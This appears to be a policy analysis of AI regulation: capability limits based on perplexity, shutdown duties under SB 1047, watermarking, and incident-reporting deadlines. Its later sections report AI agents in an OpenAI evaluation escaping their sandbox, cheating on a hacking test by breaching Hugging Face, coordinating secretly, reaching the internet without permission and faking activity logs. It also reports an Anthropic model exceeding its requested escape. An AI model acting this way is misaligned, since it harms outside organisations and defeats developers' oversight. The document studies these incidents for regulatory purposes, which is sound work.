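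Every model favored elite graduates in every round, so an audit from 2025 was still right about the direction of the bias in 2026. But the size of the bias had changed, and in one replacement model it appeared in the decision whether to invest, not in the amount. Under a rule with a numerical pass mark, the size determines whether a service passes. A Chinese service that passed at 91 percent could fall below 90 after a small change to the underlying model, and its assessment report would look just as valid as before.

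Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and attaching a version record to each response, so that customers can tell which model produced it. China's standard already requires companies to have a process for reassessing a service after "important" updates, though it doesn't define "important". Frontier developers are better placed than the employers in New York because they know when they change their models, but their customers and regulators usually have to rely on what the developers disclose.

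### Perplexity as a limit on capability

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training teaches it to reason or to act as an assistant. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that pretraining loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

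At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, its prediction cost −log₂ *p* bits: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, 3 for an eighth. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average cost per token:

perplexity = 2^(total bits ÷ number of tokens)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, they take 1, 2 and 3 bits. That is 6 bits in total, or 2 per token, for a perplexity of 2², or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The total number of bits is also roughly the space a computer would need to store the text using the model's predictions, which is why researchers describe pretraining as learning to compress.

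*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's measurements on November 22 and argued for perplexity as a metric that developers could share. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards compression as the main source of a model's general intelligence, which other techniques then put to use. The post proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One example of the progress required is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know which ones.

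That last admission also supports using perplexity, which may show that a model has improved before anyone knows what the improvement lets it do. A benchmark covers only the abilities its designers thought of. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, which would make behavioral tests less reliable.

Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would remain effective as training became more efficient. A staff member of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and base limits on.

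So far this is a proposal for companies to adopt, and no legislature has enacted it. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed it with a broader appeal for developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### Tokens, bytes and the choice of text

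Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and companies do this differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each needing 300 bits. One divides it into 100 tokens, at 3 bits each, for a perplexity of 2^3, or 8. The other divides it into 80 tokens, at 3.75 bits each, for a perplexity of 2^3.75, or about 13.5. If the lowest perplexity allowed were 10, the first model would break the limit and the second would not.

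Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A per-token comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI's own figures may have a similar problem, because between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how it splits text into tokens, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published graph does not correct for this.

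Measuring per byte removes the problem. A byte is a fixed unit of computer storage, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. If the passage is 400 bytes long, both models need 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75 bits per byte, however they divide the passage.

A model's perplexity still depends on the text used to test it. Computer code is more predictable than poetry, so a company that tested its models on code would report lower figures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company currently uses its own data and units, so one can compare only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves. OpenAI also concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts. The third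 party would have to keep these texts out of everyone's training data, but under a limit developers would have little to gain from training on them, because doing so would make their models appear closer to the limit.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

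The most serious problem is that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this with four OpenAI models, using a combined score for general capability. The figures come from Lorica and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
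| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower, so better | 137 |

A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which was more capable. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, even though they came out almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and from training done after pretraining. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's perplexity, GPT-5.2 might have complied. Pretraining has improved rapidly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would constrain developers more now than it would have then.

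Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models whose developers publish the weights, capability at a given perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could slow progress by roughly half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold. Companies under a limit would presumably spend more on reinforcement learning, and the limit would then slow progress less.

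Kaplan also fears that shift in investment. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that defects in some of them contributed to recent incidents. A limit on pretraining could therefore push companies toward the kind of training that Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior.

The remaining objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would assign Z a probability of zero. The loss on a prediction, −log₂ *p*, grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones may exist, and it may be unclear whether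 some count as cheating. For instance, a company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, which would also change the measurement. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability came back.

Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. They worry that companies would keep inventing better training methods without using them, so progress would jump if the limit were lifted or somebody stole the methods. They also point out that Pachocki names nobody to judge compliance. But they expect a first standard to improve over time and think observers would probably notice flagrant cheating.

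Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but measuring them brings back the difficulties with benchmarks, since a finished model's capability has to be measured with tests, which models outgrow. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, reduces the problem because its maintainers can add harder tests as models saturate the old ones. But a law that named the index would give them considerable influence over who is regulated.

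Perplexity seems more useful as a warning than as a limit, because a sharp fall would be a good reason to examine a model closely, but a high figure would be poor evidence that the model was safe.

### "State of the art" instead of a named test

The EU avoids naming specific tests. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and the accompanying Code of Practice asks for at least that standard. The Code mentions types of evaluation, such as question sets and red-teaming, but does not prescribe a particular benchmark or pass mark.

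This wording has worked well over the past year. The duties began to apply in August 2025, before ARC-AGI-3 or the Remote Labor Index existed. Developers could start using either test, and stop once it was no longer informative, without an amendment to the Code. The wording can also cover agents, which China's question banks do not. Once good tests for agents exist, a developer that tests only its model's answers has fallen behind the state of the art.

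The disadvantage is that developers and regulators lose a clear answer about whether a developer has complied. A Chinese service fails if only 89 percent of its answers pass, but a European regulator who suspects that a developer tested its model badly has to show that better methods were available and that the developer should have used them. The developer will often know more about the available methods than the regulator, particularly if the best ones are its competitors' secrets. In a young field, the best available test may also be a poor one, so a company can meet the standard without learning much about the risk.

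How serious this drawback is depends on what the test is for. China's censors lose little by fixing a score because they have a fairly settled idea of which content they want to keep out. There is no equally settled way to measure whether a model could help make a weapon or escape its developer's control. For those risks, a fixed score would give companies certainty about compliance but give the public little information about safety, so the EU's vaguer wording is the better choice for now.

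TC260 partly compromised in its 2024 document by letting a company depart from the specified measures if it explained its alternative in detail and proved that the alternative achieved the same safety effect. The company still had to record that it did not conform, so it gained less protection than if it had followed the rule. A more generous rule could treat a proven alternative as full compliance, so that cautious companies could rely on a fixed test while others used a better one. The regulator would then need staff who could judge the proof.

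## Safeguards required inside the model and the shutdown clause of SB 1047

Legislators can require developers to build a safeguard into a model or the system that runs it, instead of prescribing how to test the model. Legislators can specify a method, as in Schuett and colleagues' example of mandatory RLHF, or a function, such as the ability to shut a model down. The EU's requirement that developers mark AI-generated content also specifies a function, but it applies only as far as is technically feasible.

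### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed in late August, would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a model above the bill's compute and cost thresholds. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, along with the model and all its derivatives where the developer controlled them. The bill left the engineering to the developer and did not define "promptly".

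Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered without fine-tuning, for example by giving them new tools. Fine-tuning means adjusting a trained model's parameters with additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer, with their own shutdown duty. A copy fine-tuned with less computation was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under the literal text, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was therefore not a derivative. This was probably a drafting error, since most fine-tuning is cheap.

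The developer also had to describe in its safety protocol when it would carry out a full shutdown and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The company decided whether to shut down, and state officials could not order it to, although the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance each year. But the bill's largest fines, up to 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation, would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that never built a shutdown capability could have avoided those fines if neither occurred.

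The bill placed a similar duty on companies that run large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. This gave someone other than the developer a way to stop a model. The bill covered clusters that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which 10^26 operations take about 12 days.

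### The veto and the clause's return

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models and did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, but he did not mention the shutdown clause. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

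OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face were among the bill's public critics, and one complaint was that it contained "technically infeasible requirements", according to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it, Pho reports. CSIS describes the shutdown clause as one of the bill's most controversial provisions and found no equivalent in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto did not mention a kill switch either.

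In September 2026, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order did not require a shutoff but asked experts to consider one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Five days later Newsom named four advisers, and the proposals they were to consider included requiring companies to develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

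The resulting recommendations, published in November, go further than SB 1047. Developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut down their models, and state officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority". Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

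Congress has a similar proposal. In July, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants it passed before the next Congress begins, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

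The clause therefore disappeared for political reasons, since no technical change between 2024 and 2026 made a shutdown capability pointless and then useful again. The attacks made the danger more concrete, and politicians who had rejected or ignored the idea took it up.

### What a full shutdown would reach now

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, some of its wording would have stayed meaningful longer than the rest. Where a model runs and who controls it there determine how much of its activity a full shutdown could stop.

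| Where the model or its effects are | Would SB 1047's developer duty apply? |
|---|---|
| A training run for a covered model | Yes |
| The developer's own chatbot or paid service | Yes |
| Agents in the developer's internal tests | Yes, though somebody must first notice a problem |
| A copy on a cloud company's servers | Probably, if the developer can withdraw it |
| A copy in a customer's own data center | Unclear |
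| Weights that anyone can download | Only for copies the developer still controls |
| Programs or accounts an agent has left on other companies' systems | Not unless they include a copy of the model that the developer controls |

The shutdown duty is weakest for open-weight models, which others can download and run themselves. The developer can stop its own service but cannot recall the copies. SB 1047's drafters anticipated this, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the duty as covering models that companies "directly control". This limit made the duty possible to meet, but it also meant that a developer could comply in full while thousands of copies kept running elsewhere. The bill addressed that danger by separately banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

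The bill does not define "controlled", so it is unclear whether a developer controls copies on customers' machines. Suppose a bank runs an encrypted copy of a model in its own data center and needs a new license key from the developer every month. The developer can stop the copy by withholding the next key, but the copy might keep running for another four weeks. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to control, and whether a shutdown that takes four weeks is prompt.

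The duty on cluster operators would have filled only part of this gap, because it applied only when a customer used enough computation to train a covered model. Running a model takes far less computation. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a customer running a trillion-parameter model would have to generate 50 trillion tokens to use 10^26 operations. Someone running a few stolen copies on rented machines would probably never generate close to that many.

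Agents make it harder still to say what a shutdown should stop. One company may develop the model, a second host it, and a third build the agent that a customer connects to its email and databases. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers, inference providers (which host and run models), deployers and users, and asks governments to require each to secure the systems it controls. SB 1047 gave duties to developers and large cluster operators, but not to ordinary deployers or users. If the developer stopped the model, the agent would get no further instructions from it. But a program the agent had already started on someone else's server could keep running, and stolen passwords would still work. An agent designed to use several companies' models could also switch to another.

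Even so, the clause would have been relevant to the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls isolating them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. If those models were above the thresholds, SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to be able to shut them down, because they were under its control. OpenAI would still have needed to discover the problem quickly, and a shutdown capability doesn't ensure that.

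Requiring a full shutdown may also have been a mistake. SB 1047 did not require any smaller response, such as suspending one customer's agents or cutting off a model's internet access. The more businesses and public services depend on a model, the more damage a complete shutdown causes and the less willing anyone will be to order it. Lieu's wording fits that situation better because it includes throttling and suspension. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who may trigger the switch, what it turns off and when its use is justified.

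Changes in technology have weakened the compute threshold that triggers the clause, since capable models can now be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They have also exposed gaps in what the word "controlled" covers. Developers' central duty, to be able to shut down the models they run themselves, still makes sense and remains feasible.

### The case for regulating the model itself

A shutdown can limit harm during an incident. An incident report due within 72 hours may help officials and other companies prevent the next attack, but the agent could have finished the current one by then. Whistleblower protection and published safety plans also reduce danger only if somebody acts on the information. A safeguard in the model or the system around it can work before any official has read a report.

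An auditor could also test a shutdown duty in advance by asking a developer to withdraw a model from a sample of servers and measuring how long it takes. This would be a better check than reading a policy document, and the auditor would not have to judge how dangerous the model is. The November recommendations come close to this by calling for what the Governor of California describes as "verified" shutdown protocols.

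A legal duty to have a shutdown capability would be most useful for making developers decide beforehand who has the authority to stop a service at any hour, and check that backup copies will stop too. Some may object that the law would add nothing because developers can already turn off their own servers, but a developer that can do so may not have settled these matters. A more serious objection is that an intruder or an official acting in bad faith could use the switch to interrupt services that people rely on. This is a reason to restrict who can use the switch and require them to record their reasons, but it is a stronger argument against a broad state power than against requiring companies to have the capability.

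### Naming a training method

A rule that named a training method would have become outdated much faster than SB 1047's shutdown duty. Schuett and colleagues' hypothetical RLHF rule contains two technical assumptions: that people supply the feedback, and that the model learns from it by reinforcement learning.

Developers were already moving away from both reinforcement learning and human feedback when the chapter appeared in 2024. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on human preferences with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model to favor the preferred answer without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic had been replacing some human ratings with a model's judgments of which answer better followed a set of written principles. Under a strict reading of the rule, Meta's method would fail because it was not reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's would fail because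 some of the feedback did not come from humans, whether or not the resulting models were safe.

Since then, the main change has been the growth of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, learned to reason from automatic checks on its answers, without human ratings. OpenAI has also trained reasoning models on the text of its safety rules, so they can work out how the rules apply before answering. Human ratings are still useful, particularly where no automatic check exists, but training on them is now one of several methods.

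The rule would also fail to achieve its purpose even if developers complied. It does not specify which answers the raters should prefer, so a developer could use RLHF only to make a chatbot more entertaining. An inspector could confirm from training records that the developer had used RLHF, but would learn very little about the model's behavior. A rule requiring the model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon would still apply if training methods changed, although the inspector would need a good test of refusals.

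### Marking content "as far as technically feasible"

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Act, as passed in 2024, set this duty to begin in August 2026.

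The European Commission's first draft code of practice on marking, published in December 2025, accepted that no single technique was sufficient. It called for providers to combine metadata (information attached to the file) with an invisible watermark in the content. It also called for tools that let others detect the marks, and for marks that survive common changes such as cropping, compression and paraphrasing.

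Metadata is easy to lose, since a screenshot of an image does not keep it. Watermarks are harder to remove, but editing weakens the statistical pattern they depend on. In one simple scheme for text, a secret key divides the possible tokens at each point into two halves, and the model slightly favors one half. Favored tokens make up about 50 percent of ordinary text. If they make up 70 percent of marked text, a marked 200-token passage contains about 140 of them instead of 100, a count that fewer than one in ten million unmarked passages would reach by chance. If somebody rewrites half the tokens, the expected count falls to 120, which about one unmarked passage in 350 reaches by chance. A detector would then have to miss many edited passages or wrongly flag many human-written ones.

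Image watermarks have a similar weakness. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) attacked several leading schemes by altering the visual frequencies that carry their signal. Without access to the detector, it reduced detection to 43 percent even for the most resistant scheme. Zhang and colleagues had argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that an attacker who can make small random changes to content and tell whether its quality has suffered can eventually remove any watermark without making the content noticeably worse. The proof relies on assumptions that may not hold for every type of content, and most people who share an AI-generated picture will not try to remove its watermark. Watermarks can therefore still help identify ordinary AI-generated material, but they offer little protection against a determined forger.

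The feasibility wording keeps Article 50 from requiring the impossible. It also lets the duty become stricter as marking improves, which a rule naming one watermark would not do. But the duty weakens if attacks improve faster than watermarks, because less is then feasible, and providers can remain in compliance while their marks protect fewer people. Violations are also hard to prove, as they are under the EU's "state of the art" wording for tests.

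SB 1047's shutdown duty had no such qualification, but it covered only models under the developer's control. A firm duty with a narrow scope is better when companies can reliably do what it requires, as they can when stopping their own servers. Nobody can yet guarantee that marking will work, so a marking rule has to make some allowance for feasibility, but regulators could pair that allowance with a published minimum. For example, they might require a detector to recognize a stated share of images after ordinary cropping and compression, and raise that share as the techniques improve.

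## Incident reporting deadlines and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

A deadline for reporting serious incidents is a process rule that should survive almost any change in AI, because a fixed number of days means the same thing whatever kind of model caused the incident. But in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. The deadline was still workable, but the law's definition of a reportable incident is narrow, and it became narrower while the bill was in the legislature.

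### Deadlines, recipients and contents

California allows 15 days for most reports, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm.

| Rule | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
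| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Learns facts that support a reasonable belief in an incident | A state agency and the attorney general |
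| EU Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | As above |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | As above | As above |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | As above | As above |

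The deadline's starting point matters because a company seldom learns about an incident all at once. Under the Illinois wording, a developer can't wait until its own investigation ends to report. California's word "discovering" is less clear, and a developer could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until it had confirmed every part of the legal definition. The New York entry in the table follows the governor's announcement of December 2025. A deadline that runs from when the company "determines" that an incident occurred would leave similar room for delay.

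A Californian report can be short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. Signatories to the EU Code provide more detail, including the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved and their response. They then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

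Californian reports are confidential. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will give the legislature and the governor an annual summary without company names. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could have filed its own report, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

### SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident

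The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Interference with model weights.** This covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". (Exfiltration means copying them out of the developer's systems.)
- **Catastrophic harm.** This is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The bar is the same as in Illinois: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage.
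- **Loss of control.** A developer must report losing control of a frontier model if this causes "death or bodily injury".
- **Deception.** This applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". It must do so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The manner of the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

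If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, the first branch would not require a report until someone used the model to hurt people, because the theft itself would injure nobody. By then the state would have lost most of the benefit of an early warning.

Only the deception branch can apply before anyone suffers harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition. The two states' shorter deadlines will therefore bring faster reports of the same rare events.

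### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) gives the fullest timeline of the incident. After the models escaped their isolated environment, they searched other companies' systems for the answers to the hacking test they were taking. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

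| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes testing |
| July 10 to 13 | Agents find Hugging Face credentials, enter its systems and spread through them |
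| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported the June alert, drawing on OpenAI's technical report. Accounts of the attack's first day differ. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face dated the attack from July 9 to July 13. According to OpenAI, the agents spent July 9 breaking into an application on another cloud platform, Modal, and first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11.

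About 1,200 agents found the improvised message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Brandon Pho's article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI didn't know either. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after its July 16 announcement to ask whether OpenAI was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

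Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local describes these cases as frontier AI systems gaining unauthorized access to other organizations' production systems. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not previously disclosed.

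### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force that July. Three of its four categories of reportable incident plainly don't cover the breach. The categories for model weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and there was none. The catastrophic risk category includes autonomous cyberattacks, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

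Most public accounts conclude only that the incident did not have to be reported. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. According to The Next Web, Politico also reported that the incident fell outside the disclosure rules. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

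Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the answer was unclear, because the breach might meet each condition of the deception branch:

- **Deceptive techniques.** The models tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
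- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because a breach with limited financial harm is a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

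Their reading of the evaluation exclusion is better than KQED's. SB 53 excludes only deception that the evaluation was meant to bring out, not everything that happens during an evaluation. In an earlier case, an early Mythos model from Anthropic escaped from a closed test environment and sent a message at a researcher's request. KQED reports that it then went beyond the request and found a way to reach the wider internet. The exclusion fits the requested escape, but it fits the additional steps less well. At OpenAI, some of the unauthorized communication had also begun in training runs, which were not evaluations.

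Evidence published after the hearing strengthens the case for a duty. An independent report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs is much closer to deceiving a developer's monitoring than stealing test answers is. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" and said current capabilities could lead to losing control of models. That supports the third condition, but the company also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A regulator would have to decide whether behavior under weakened safeguards demonstrates an increased risk of catastrophe.

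It is also uncertain whether SB 53 covered the models, because OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train them. If the main research model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI had no duty to report that model's behavior, however deceptive it was.

By late August, the available evidence supported a reasonable argument that the deception branch applied. But a company deciding in July whether to report would have had an easy excuse not to. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need incident reports to find out whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, yet SB 53 makes those conclusions a condition of reporting.

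### The same breach under EU rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition includes serious harm to property and infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights. The attack on Hugging Face, which gave agents administrator-level access to several of its computing clusters, seems to be the kind of breach this deadline is meant to cover.

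OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so an initial report would have been due by July 25, without anyone having to prove deception or estimate catastrophic risk.

The main doubt is whether European law applied to OpenAI's research model. The duties apply to models on the EU market, and under the AI Act's recitals they should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights. OpenAI could have argued that the research model was exempt. But the Code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, the attack affected an outside company, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, its involvement alone would be a good reason to report the incident.

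So the European reporting duty probably applied, at least to Sol's part in the breach, while the Californian duty only arguably did. OpenAI didn't mention a report to the AI Office in its August account. The Commission had no power to fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so it could have done little about a missing report in July.

### Late discovery and the Medicare portal

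OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after recognizing it. If every law had covered the breach and the deadlines had run from July 20, OpenAI would have met even the 72-hour deadline by telling officials when it told the public, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference.

The length of the deadline matters a great deal for near misses, such as the earlier warnings in this case. SB 53 mostly doesn't cover near misses, but suppose a law had required developers to report when agents under test reached the internet without permission, and the clock had started with the alert on June 27. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by June 30, ten days before the agents found Hugging Face's credentials. With California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack.

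Companies also need a rule about whose knowledge starts the reporting clock. One OpenAI team had seen the message board in late May, but the company says its significance was not apparent to the leaders handling the security incident in July. If the clock starts only when senior managers understand an event, they have little reason to make sure that warnings reach them.

A deadline that runs from discovery works properly only alongside some duty to monitor, because a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never discover them. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

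A victim that doesn't detect a breach itself may not hear about it for months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

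If OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach in June, even a 15-day deadline would have run out by mid-July. If it found the breach only while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack, the 15 days would have started then. Either way, SB 53 would have been little help to Australia, because the breach caused no known injury and reports go to California. The duty to tell victims of an intrusion comes mostly from older data-breach notification laws.

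### Overtaken by technology or narrowed in bargaining

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzed a July 2025 version of the bill that had a considerably wider definition. The bill's history therefore doesn't give much support to the idea that SB 53 is silent because legislators could not have foreseen agents attacking strangers to cheat on a test.

| Part of the definition | July 2025 version | As signed in September 2025 |
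|---|---|---|
| Interference with weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
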